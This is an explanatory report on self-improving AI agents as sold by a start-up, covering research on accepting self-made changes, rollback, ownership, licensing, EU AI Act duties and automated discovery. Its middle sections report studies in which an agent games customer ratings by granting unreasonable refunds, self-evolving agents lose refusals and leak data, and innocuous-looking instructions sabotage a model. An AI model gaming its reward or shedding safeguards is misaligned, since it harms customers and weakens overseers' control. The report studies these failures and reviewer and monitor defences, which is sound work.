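In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a system can pick out its own good changes. Their agents trade in a simulated market based on real prices. The agents' weights stay fixed, but they write themselves memories and *skills*, documents on how to do a kind of task. After each chance to update, the researchers froze a copy of the agent and tested it on episodes the agent had never learned from.

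In one experiment they compared a loose acceptance rule with a rule that demanded an improvement and looked for regressions.

| | Loose rule | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Harmful changes accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better versions rejected | 0% | 16.5% |
| Agreement between the system's own test and the unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |

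The safeguards halved the harm, mostly by accepting far fewer changes. They didn't make the system's own test any better at predicting results on unseen episodes. Having the agent propose four changes at a time instead of one didn't solve the problem either. The best of the four was better than the single proposal, but the gap between the best change and the one the system chose also grew.

Text outside the weights can also cause something very like forgetting. One method, SkillOpt, made agents better at the kind of task they were practising. When they then learned unrelated tasks, their performance on the original one declined slightly less often than that of agents that never learned, but the worst declines were much larger. So changing instructions instead of weights isn't automatically safe. No method could reliably revise a rule after the market had changed, as a wholesaler would need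 to when a supplier renegotiates who pays for freight.

SkillBoost, which comes from largely the same team as the benchmark, did best overall but still got worse at the original task in 21% of cases. A simulated market is noisier than an accounts department, so a company's own tests may well predict better than these did.

### Undoing a change, and finding out too late

A company that keeps a copy of each version can return to the last good one, which is called *rollback*. This is fairly easy for text. With weights, the company has to restore the whole earlier set, because nobody can pick out the numbers that hold one bad lesson. If the bad lesson is three months old, the company also loses the good lessons since then, unless it has kept the training examples and repeats the training without the bad ones. Lightweight updates help because each is a small separate file that the company can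 remove, though later updates may depend on the removed one.

Rolling back a faulty version restores the software but doesn't undo what that version did, such as sending payments. If its decisions remain in the record of past work, the restored system may learn from them again.

Many outcomes also arrive late. Suppose the wholesaler's agent changes every week, and an auditor finds duplicate payments after 90 days. By then, about a dozen more changes will have followed the one that caused the problem. Waiting 90 days to evaluate each change would limit the system to four improvements a year. It is more practical to accept changes provisionally, check a random sample of finished work by hand, and log which version made each decision.

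Late outcomes can also be one-sided. Suppliers complain within days when they are underpaid but may never mention an overpayment, so a system that learns from complaints would gradually learn to overpay slightly.

### Satisfying the measure instead of the aim

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found an agent doing much the same thing with refunds. It handled simulated customers for 100 rounds and remembered how each one had rated it. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behavior was good until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

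They also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which memories of past successes pointed towards a bad shortcut. Without these memories, none of the seven models they tested took the shortcut. With them, the models took it in 71.8% of cases on average. This fell to 51.4% when the models were reminded that memories were for reference and that the agent must decide for itself. The researchers designed the memories to be tempting, so the figures show how easily the models go wrong but don't measure how often a working agent would do so.

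The refund agent was maximising ratings, as the company had asked. Better statistics wouldn't have helped, because ratings really did go up. The company would have had to measure something else, such as money refunded or the share of refunds that a supervisor would have allowed. Noeri measures quality by the customer's own standards, so each customer has to choose a measure that an ingenious system can't satisfy with a shortcut.

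### Unsafe behaviour learned from harmless work

Self-changing systems can also lose safe behaviour without a faulty reward. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on problems they set themselves. All became less safe, although the problems contained nothing obviously harmful. One declined gradually over 200 training steps. Later safety training raised another model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.8%, which was still below its level before it trained on its own problems.

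Changes outside the weights had similar effects. After a coding agent stored strategies from ordinary programming work, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the cause. They had agents collect experience only from harmless tasks, then asked them to do harmful things in a web browser. As a control, they replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

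| Model | Before learning | With stored experience | With extra text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The control rules out a longer prompt as the explanation. Stored experience mostly describes how to get things done and rarely when to stop, so it pushes the agent towards acting. None of the seven models in the longer tests recovered with time. When the researchers let agents remember refusals as well, the agents became safer but began to refuse harmless requests.

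The same tilt could matter for an invoice agent, even though few people ask one to do anything harmful. In the invented example, about 700 corrections a week were all for invoices that the agent held and should have paid. If the agent learns from these to pay more readily in general, instead of learning a rule about freight, it will be easier to defraud.

Suppliers have since replaced most of these models. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, as personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. The self-changing assistants usually completed more tasks than unchanging ones, but they also disclosed information or took actions that the unchanging ones didn't. For example, an assistant that learned to combine calendar, email and insurance records to prepare for a medical appointment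 might later do the same when answering an employer's request. Das and colleagues refined the tasks until failures appeared, so their work shows that the problem exists in newer models but not how common it is.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes one way a self-improving system can get worse. An agent does a task unsafely and saves the procedure as a skill under the task's label, such as "monitoring". Later it gets a harmless monitoring task, finds the skill by its name and repeats the unsafe steps.

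### What a person can approve

In all these experiments, software decided which changes to accept. Dina reports that Noeri's system explains each proposed change and a person decides whether to accept it. That could prevent many of the problems above, provided the person can tell a bad change from a good one.

A person reviewing an edited instruction has a real chance of catching a bad change. The wholesaler's finance manager can read "compare only the lines for goods" and remember a supplier whose contract expires in January, which no test on past invoices would have shown. If an agent proposed a rule that refunds lead to good ratings, a competent manager would strike it out in seconds.

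Reading a prompt or program doesn't always reveal the harm it can do, though. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse, to look for harmless-looking instructions that make a model fail. Adding sentences about honey never spoiling and dolphins sleeping with one eye open cut GPT-5 Mini's score on 30 competition problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied out a placeholder where the answer should have been. A reviewer would have thought the additions odd but harmless, while a test of a few dozen problems exposes them at once. Shao and colleagues had a less contrived example, in which a program that optimised a coding system settled on writing three solutions and combining them, which sounds like good practice. The system's refusal rate for harmful requests dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step favoured the most detailed solution, which was often the most harmful.

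The manager can't review a change to the weights by reading it, because even a lightweight update consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, and the accompanying explanation can describe only what the training was for. She can look at the training examples, the test results, and the cases where the old and new versions disagree, which are probably the most useful to show her. The freight instruction changed the outcome for 32 of the 1,000 test invoices, and she could read all 32 in an hour or two. The same comparison works for new weights, as long as the test invoices include the kinds of case that might go wrong.

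She should also compare each version with both the original and the previous one. Suppose ten updates each make the agent half a percentage point worse at stopping suspicious invoices. No single drop would stand out in a test of 1,000 invoices, but together they would add up to a five-point decline. Testing every version on a fixed set of invoices that the agent must always hold, including some fraudulent ones, would show this decline.

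Approval covers only what counts as a change. The launch reports don't list stored experience among the things that can change, though stored experience is what misled the refund agent. Noeri promises to draw lessons from every task. If those lessons go into a memory that the agent consults, and a person reviews only edited instructions, much of the learning will happen without approval. If every lesson needs approval, the wholesaler's manager will have 1,200 to read each week. Noeri could group the lessons into a few proposed rules, but it hasn't explained how it handles this.

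Das and colleagues suggest a monitor that could assist whoever approves changes to the system. The safety failures of their self-changing assistants left signs in the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, and a monitor that read this reasoning reduced unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. Such a monitor works on every task, whereas an approver sees a change once, before it is used.

Noeri hasn't published how many proposals its customers' reviewers reject, or how many approved ones turned out badly. A customer could test its own reviewer by putting a few known harmful changes in the queue, each with a confident explanation, and counting how many she approves. If she approves most of them, the approval step is a formality, and the company should have her write better tests instead.

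## What a company owns, depends on and answers for

According to Dina, Noeri's promise that a customer's AIs "remain entirely yours" covers data, workflows and models. The promise settles ownership between Noeri and its customer, but it doesn't bind the other companies whose work is in the system or the governments that regulate it.

### What the system is made of

Suppose the invented wholesaler has used Noeri's software for a year, and its invoice agent now runs on a small open-weight model that the improvement loop has fine-tuned. In the table, "the supplier" is whoever provides that layer.

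| Layer | Who holds it | Can the wholesaler move it? | If the supplier leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, including clerks' corrections | The wholesaler, and Noeri if its software keeps copies | Yes, once exported | The wholesaler keeps what it has exported |
| Instructions and workflows | The wholesaler, by Noeri's promise | Yes, but a new model may need different wording | They still work |
| Tools | Probably the wholesaler | Yes, unless they rely on Noeri's software | They still work, with the same exception |
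| Fine-tuned weights | The wholesaler, by Noeri's promise | Only if it can download them | A downloaded copy still works |
| Base model | The developer, with a licensed copy for the wholesaler | Yes, within the licence | The copy still works, but no new versions come |
| Software that runs the loop | Noeri | Unknown | Unknown |
| Computing power | A cloud company, or the wholesaler | Yes | The wholesaler rents or buys elsewhere |

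The wholesaler probably owns the tools, but this isn't certain because the launch reports mention data, workflows and models, but not the programs that the AI writes for itself. A court might well treat those programs as part of the workflow. A one-line contract clause could remove the doubt.

Owning data doesn't stop others from learning from it. In *Customer data for AI use*, Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI supplier twenty years of failure records and troubleshooting guides. The supplier removes every name and serial number before using the records to improve its own system. That system can still learn which failures the manufacturer takes seriously and which repairs have worked, which may be what the manufacturer most wants to keep from its competitors. To show that such records also have a market price, Brown cites Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' business data,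 with personal details removed, for a reported $10 million.

The same could happen with an improvement loop. If Noeri's software learns from one wholesaler that freight lines cause most wrongly held invoices, it could suggest the freight rule to the next wholesaler on its first day. That would help the new customer, but it would make Noeri the consultant who works for every competitor. Noeri hasn't disclosed whether lessons pass between customers.

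A company can own fine-tuned weights and still depend on the base model, because a lightweight update works only with the model it was trained for. The training examples will therefore probably be worth more in the long run than the weights. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, which are numbers that a training program has set. In practice, an owner relies on having a copy, keeping it secret and having a good contract.

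### Leaving Noeri

Noeri hasn't disclosed whether a former customer may keep running the loop, so it is unknown whether the system would keep improving after a customer left. The website has terms of service, but a business would normally look for the answer in its own contract, and Noeri hasn't published a customer contract.

Oumi also sells software for building models. Under its *Terms of Use*, customers own the training datasets they create with the software, while Oumi keeps the software, its base models and its tooling. If Noeri does the same, a wholesaler that leaves would take a good agent with it, but the agent would no longer learn.

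The wholesaler could rebuild part of the loop, because the code for GEPA, the program that rewrites instructions, is free to download. But it would have to hire someone to run the program, and retraining the weights would be harder still.

Before signing, a buyer can ask for the full record of corrections in an ordinary file format, every past version with its test results, and the scripts that trained the model. It can also ask for the right to run the loop for a year or two after leaving. Since Noeri is a start-up less than a year old, a careful buyer might also want *escrow*, in which a third party keeps a copy of the seller's code and releases it to customers if the seller fails.

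### What an open-weight licence allows

Qwen3-8B, the small model the ToolOrchestra researchers started from, is released under Apache 2.0, one of the most permissive licences. Anyone may use, change and sell the model, and the developer can't revoke the licence for a version already released, except from someone who sues over patents.

Other licences set extra conditions for large users. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 required a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 let large companies use the model, but a product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. Terms are getting stricter, according to a joint report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The report describes new licences that require some large commercial users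 to negotiate a separate agreement (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

Probably none of these conditions would apply to an invoice agent that only the wholesaler's staff use. They matter more to a large retailer that offers a model to its shoppers.

A stricter licence for the next version usually doesn't affect the copy a company already has, so the developer's power is over upgrades. The company can switch to another developer, but it still depends on someone continuing to release good weights for free or on acceptable terms.

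Open-weight licences also normally supply the model "as is", with no warranty. A company that rents a model can negotiate for its supplier to cover certain claims, such as copyright claims over the model's output. An owner who downloads free weights usually has to bear the cost of such claims alone.

### Training on a rented model's answers

Distillation, one of the methods Noeri's researchers work on, can conflict with the terms for rented models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* give customers ownership of the model's outputs only if they comply with the rest of the agreement, and Anthropic has prohibited customers from using its service to train competing models. OpenAI's business terms in 2025 contained a similar ban, except for models that classify or organise data and that the customer doesn't sell or distribute.

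This creates a difficulty for a company that wants to move from renting a model to owning one. The wholesaler's rented model reads about a million invoices a year, and those readings would be excellent training material for a small model that does the same job for less. The small model would clearly compete with the supplier in the sense that it takes over work the supplier was charging for, although the wholesaler wouldn't be selling a rival product. A cautious lawyer would ask the supplier for written permission to train it.

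The clerks' corrections, about 62,000 a year, and the purchase orders don't raise this problem. The wholesaler could also use an open-weight model to produce the training answers, if the licence permits it. DeepSeek expressly allowed distillation when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Noeri says its AI learns from the customer's own traffic, which for many customers will be full of answers from rented models. Noeri hasn't explained how it keeps those answers out of training, or whether suppliers have agreed to their use.

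Suppliers also use technical measures to prevent distillation. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models since it introduced them in 2024, partly for competitive reasons, so imitators see only the answer and a summary of the reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic described software that looks for patterns of distillation in its traffic, aimed mainly at rival developers. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs on a large scale. But a company that processes invoices by sending a million similar requests and saving every answer may also look like a distiller.

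### Customers who lost access

Choi and Guestrin worry that a supplier can change its terms at will, and some suppliers have cut off particular customers. In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of its direct supply of Claude 3 models to Windsurf, which made a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to find capacity at other firms that hosted the models.

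Anthropic's notice periods for retiring a model didn't help Windsurf, because Anthropic had decided to stop supplying one customer, not to retire the model. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself and told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Claude ahead of the launch of GPT-5.

Both cases support the claim that a supplier can act quickly, but they are weak evidence about the risk to a wholesaler, which doesn't compete with Anthropic. A rule that Anthropic introduced in September 2025 better illustrates the risk to an ordinary company. It barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned by firms from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell, such as China. A European manufacturer could therefore lose access to its model if a Chinese firm bought most of its shares. An open-weight model that it had already downloaded would keep working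 after the sale.

### The dispute over Chinese base models

Governments can also limit which models a company uses, including models it holds itself. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) advises against building American products on Chinese open-weight models. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the report on 20 November 2026. Their investigation also considered whether US policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

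The chairs make 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that one would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Another would create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These proposals are not yet law, and they wouldn't stop a wholesaler from reading invoices with a Chinese model unless the wholesaler worked for the government or ran something like a power grid.

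They are relevant to Noeri because its published benchmark results all start from Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fine-tuning these models probably wouldn't exempt a customer from a ban. The House Homeland Security Committee stresses that a model a company has downloaded, adapted and renamed still carries the original's training and behaviour. A defence contractor that owned such a system would have to train again on another base model, perhaps Amazon's Ergo, and couldn't reuse its existing fine-tuned weights.

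IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Airbnb was using customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Both companies had come to depend on Chinese models without paying a Chinese developer or signing an agreement with one.

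The report's economic argument closely resembles Choi and Guestrin's. A cheap supplier becomes hard to replace, and then the terms change. The chairs cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, American owners would keep their copies but lose access to later versions. The committees' findings on data, however, favour owning. The committees accept that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

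### When an owner becomes a provider in EU law

The European Union's AI Act assigns most duties to the *provider* of an AI system or model, and fewer to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The definition of a provider quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* also covers a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A customer that owns its AI in the way Noeri recommends may therefore be the provider from the first day, rather than Noeri.

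The Act treats models and systems separately. A *general-purpose model*, such as Qwen or GPT-5, can do many kinds of task, and its provider's duties include documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't settle who has these duties after someone fine-tunes the model. The European Commission has addressed this in guidelines. Their main test, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or *systemic risk*, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. As a rule of thumb, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only when fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

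A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it can use a substitute. The law firm Freshfields gives this as a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for most models, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the wholesaler trains a model with 8 billion weights on a million invoices of 2,000 tokens each, it uses about

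6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 10²⁰ operations.

The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², nearly 350 times as much. Even if the wholesaler repeated the training every week for a year and a regulator counted all the runs together, the total would be about 15% of the threshold. Companies that specialise small models will therefore rarely become providers of a general-purpose model.

Companies are more likely to become providers of a *high-risk system*. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples that include software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, but not booking supplier invoices. According to the Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose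 that makes it high-risk.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* emphasises that they don't defer the duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

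| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

### Systems that keep learning after sale

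Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider carries out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which the Act defines as a later change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

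On its own, this could make weekly improvement nearly impossible, so the Act has a rule for systems that continue to learn. A change to the system or its performance doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning.

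So the law allows a system to keep learning within limits that the provider has written down beforehand. That suits a system that retrains the same model on the same kind of data, but it fits Noeri's wider promises less well, since an AI that creates new tools and finds new opportunities is valuable partly because nobody planned what it would do. It is still unclear how precisely a provider must describe future changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report from the think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

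### The wholesaler starts sorting job applications

Suppose the wholesaler is based in Rotterdam. Its invoice agent isn't high-risk, and its fine-tuning is far below the threshold for models, so the wholesaler has few obligations under the Act. In January 2028, the personnel department decides to use the agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs because it reads documents well. The Act treats that use as high-risk, and the rules for such uses have applied since December. By changing the system's purpose, the wholesaler becomes its provider and must complete the assessment before the agent ranks anyone.

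A company that builds its own hiring agent on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name is also the provider, so renting the model wouldn't have spared the wholesaler this work. It could have avoided most of the work by buying a finished hiring product and using it as instructed. The seller would then be the provider, and the wholesaler would have a deployer's lighter duties, such as overseeing the system and keeping its logs.

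The wholesaler writes a plan for future changes. The agent may retrain every month on the recruiters' decisions, as long as it still agrees with them on at least 90% of a fixed set of 500 past applications. The share of women among those it shortlists from this set may not shift by more than two percentage points. In March, an update raises agreement from 91% to 93% and shifts the share of women by one point. The update is within the plan, so it needs no new assessment.

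In May, the loop proposes a tool that looks up how far each applicant lives from the warehouse, because people with long commutes tend to leave sooner. The plan doesn't include this tool, and distance may be closely related to ethnicity in a city with segregated neighbourhoods. Adding the tool is very probably a substantial modification, so the manager can't approve it as she would a freight rule. The wholesaler must either reassess the system first or reject the tool.

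Each monthly retraining could also strengthen the agent's errors. If the agent shortlists 20 of 200 applicants, the recruiters learn how good those 20 are and almost nothing about the other 180. An agent that wrongly marks down people with career gaps would never receive evidence of that error. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by having recruiters interview a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random.

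The wholesaler can document all this only if Noeri explains how the loop selects examples, trains the model and tests the result. The Act requires a provider and the companies that supply parts of its high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The wholesaler will have the legal duty to explain the system, so it should get that agreement before the personnel department starts using the agent.

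## Can small self-improving systems make scientific discoveries?

Noeri expects small, specialised models to make it affordable for AI to form and test scientific hypotheses about molecules, proteins and, Dina reports, complex technical systems. The company hasn't announced a discovery by its own product. Its published scores in drug discovery and biology come from benchmarks, and the Stanford microbiology project began as an attempt to cut a research team's costs. The best evidence for the claim predates the company. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) describes a way to train a model on a single unsolved problem. Choi and Guestrin are among its 11 authors, but none of its five core contributors is on Noeri's founding team.

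### Training a model on one problem

The method, TTT-Discover, needs a problem for which a program can score any proposed solution. One run goes like this:

1. The program picks eight starting solutions from a store of earlier attempts. At the beginning, the store may contain only random solutions or a simple existing program.
2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each starting solution, or 512 in all. An attempt consists of reasoning and code.
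3. The program runs the code and scores the result. Invalid solutions score zero.
4. The program adds the attempts and their scores to the store.
5. It updates the model's weights once, so that attempts like the best ones become more likely.
6. After 50 rounds, it returns the best of the 25,600 attempts.

Reinforcement learning normally aims for a good average, because the trained model will go on to handle many tasks. Here nobody needs the model afterwards. A run that fails 25,599 times and breaks the record once has succeeded. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore train the model to maximise

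J(θ) = E_s [ log E_a [ e^(β R(s, a)) ] ]

where

- θ stands for the model's weights;
- s is a starting solution from the store;
- a is an attempt that the model writes from s;
- R(s, a) is the score of the resulting solution;
- β is a positive number that controls how much the best attempts count;
- E_s and E_a are averages over starting solutions and over attempts.

Suppose one version of a model scores 0.5 on every attempt, while another scores 0.2 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the tenth time. The averages are 0.5 and 0.28, so ordinary training would favour the steady version. With β = 10, the steady version's J is 5.0 and the erratic one's is 7.7, so training favours the erratic version, which could break a record of 0.9. With β = 1, the steady version again has the higher J, at 0.50 to 0.32.

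A high β makes training unstable early, and a low β leaves too little difference between good attempts later. The program therefore adjusts β for each starting solution by limiting how far one update can push the model.

The choice of starting solutions follows the same logic. The program ranks each stored solution by

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best score that any attempt starting from s has reached, and P(s) is higher when s's own score is higher. T is the number of times the program has built on any stored solution, n(s) is the number of times it has built on s or its descendants, and c sets how much weight to give to neglected solutions. The program therefore returns to mediocre solutions that once led to excellent ones, and to promising solutions it has hardly tried.

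### How much the training adds

Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The test problem was to speed up TriMul, an operation that AlphaFold uses heavily to predict protein structures. The table gives the running time of the fastest program found, in millionths of a second. The best human entry in a past competition took 1,371.

| Version of the method | Fastest program |
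|---|---|
| Complete | 1,203 |
| Trains for a good average instead of one best solution | 1,986 |
| Builds on earlier attempts without training | 2,061 |
| Trains, but starts every attempt from scratch | 5,274 |
| Neither trains nor builds on earlier attempts | 5,352 |

Building on earlier attempts, which anyone can do with a rented model, produced most of the improvement but didn't beat the best human on its own. Training for a good average hardly helped. The rest of the gain required both access to the weights and the special objective.

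This is some of the clearest evidence that a company may need to change a model's weights, although it comes from one problem. It is weaker evidence that the company must own the computers or the software, because the researchers ran their training on Tinker, a rented service from Thinking Machines Lab.

TTT-Discover also differs from the living system that Noeri sells. Forgetting doesn't matter because the model solves only one problem at a time, and it starts each new problem from the original weights. The solution lasts, but the AI doesn't get better at the customer's work unless something else records what it learned.

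### Records in mathematics, software and cell data

The main model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. The table compares its results with the best earlier results and with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without training.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Without training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
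| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an Nvidia H100 chip, millionths of a second (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest, geometry (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, scheduling, in millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
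| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set a record on every problem in the table except the second inequality. It also failed to beat the best human program for another chip operation, and a smaller model only matched the known records for packing circles into a square. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they tried, so the results don't leave out any failures.

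The improvements vary widely in size. TriMul ran 15% faster than the best human version on the H100 and took less than half as long on an older chip, the A100. In the geometry contest, the margin over the best human was about 0.01%, and the run had started from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth.

TTT-Discover made a small numerical gain on Erdős's problem, which concerns ways to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size. For every possible difference, one counts the pairs, with one number from each group, that differ by that amount. The aim is to make the largest of these counts as small as possible. For large n, mathematicians knew that the smallest achievable value of that largest count lay between 0.379005n and 0.380924n. TTT-Discover lowered the upper limit to 0.380876n, closing about 2.5% of the gap. The same model without training had already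 beaten the earlier AI record, set by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that prompts Gemini models without changing their weights.

The biology result concerns software that cleans up noisy measurements of which genes a single cell is using. TTT-Discover started from MAGIC, a widely used program for this, and improved its score on two sets of cells not used in training. OpenEvolve, a search program that used the same model without training it, came close, scoring 0.70 to TTT-Discover's 0.71 on one of the sets. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, cautioned that a better score may not lead to new biological insights. Finding out would require tests on real biological questions.

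A run cost about $500, or two cents an attempt, so the paper supports the claim that this kind of search is affordable. Its support for using small models is weaker. The much smaller Qwen3-8B also did well with the same method and beat AlphaEvolve's original result on the first inequality, but gpt-oss-120b did better on all three inequality and overlap problems. A supplier with a stronger model could also use the method.

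### Hundreds of mathematical results from one large model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased general model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model solved or made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

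The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

A large model's search can be cheap as well. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put that very roughly at $100 to $1,000, about the same as a TTT-Discover run. Including failed attempts raises the figure. If they cost as much as successes, OpenAI paid for about 11 attempts, or $1,100 to $11,000, for each problem on which it made progress. Some results also took much more work. OpenAI used a different procedure to prove a partial form of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how unevenly prime numbers can be spaced.

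OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, supports the same conclusion. It reported in August that the tokens needed to find ten new results would have cost about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's normal prices. None of these figures includes the cost of training the large model, which a customer pays for only indirectly.

In mathematics, companies don't need a small specialised model to make discovery affordable. But most of OpenAI's results answer a different kind of question from those TTT-Discover works on. TTT-Discover looks for an object with a better score, such as a faster program or a tighter numerical bound. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, single objects that disprove a general statement. Most of the others are general proofs. One of them settles whether an algorithm can tell which equations of a certain kind have solutions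 in fractions. A half-finished proof of that has no natural score, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say TTT-Discover can't yet handle problems where an answer is either right or wrong.

That difference doesn't show that the small model would win on problems with a graded score. Nobody has published a comparison of OpenAI's model and TTT-Discover on the same set of these problems with the same budget. An improvement to the large model can also help with thousands of problems, an advantage that training on one problem lacks. OpenAI began training the large model on 28 August, and by 21 September it had resolved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

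Noeri's better reply is that mathematics makes little use of what a company knows. Anyone can state an open problem in full from published work, while a chemical company's next problem may depend on ten years of failed recipes that no general model has seen. The mathematical results also have few immediate uses for such a company. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications, though he has no doubt that some will follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas.

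### When the score comes from a laboratory

Molecules and proteins are harder because no program can reliably tell whether a new one will work in a living cell. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate is nearly free, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

Suppose a laboratory can test 96 new proteins a week at $20 each. At that rate, a TTT-Discover run of 25,600 attempts would take about five years and cost $512,000, about a thousand times the model's $500 price. The price of the model would then hardly matter, since even a $5,000 model would pay for itself if its better proposals saved 1% of the tests. Noeri's argument about affordability is therefore weaker when a laboratory does the scoring than when a computer does.

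Measurement noise causes a further problem. If 512 proteins are equally good and each measurement is typically off by 5%, the highest-scoring one will appear about 15% better than average by luck alone. An objective that favours the highest score would train the model on that error. The laboratory would have to repeat the measurements behind its best results before the model learned from them, which would take more time.

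Statisticians can choose which expensive tests to run using models far smaller than any language model. Noeri's Andreas Krause co-wrote a well-known 2010 paper on one such method, *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. The method predicts each candidate's result, estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction, and tests the candidate with the highest total. If one protein has a predicted score of 70, give or take 2, and another has 65, give or take 10, the method may test the second, because it has more chance of being excellent and the laboratory will learn more from it. Noeri could use such a model to choose tests and a language model to propose candidates, but it hasn't disclosed whether it does.

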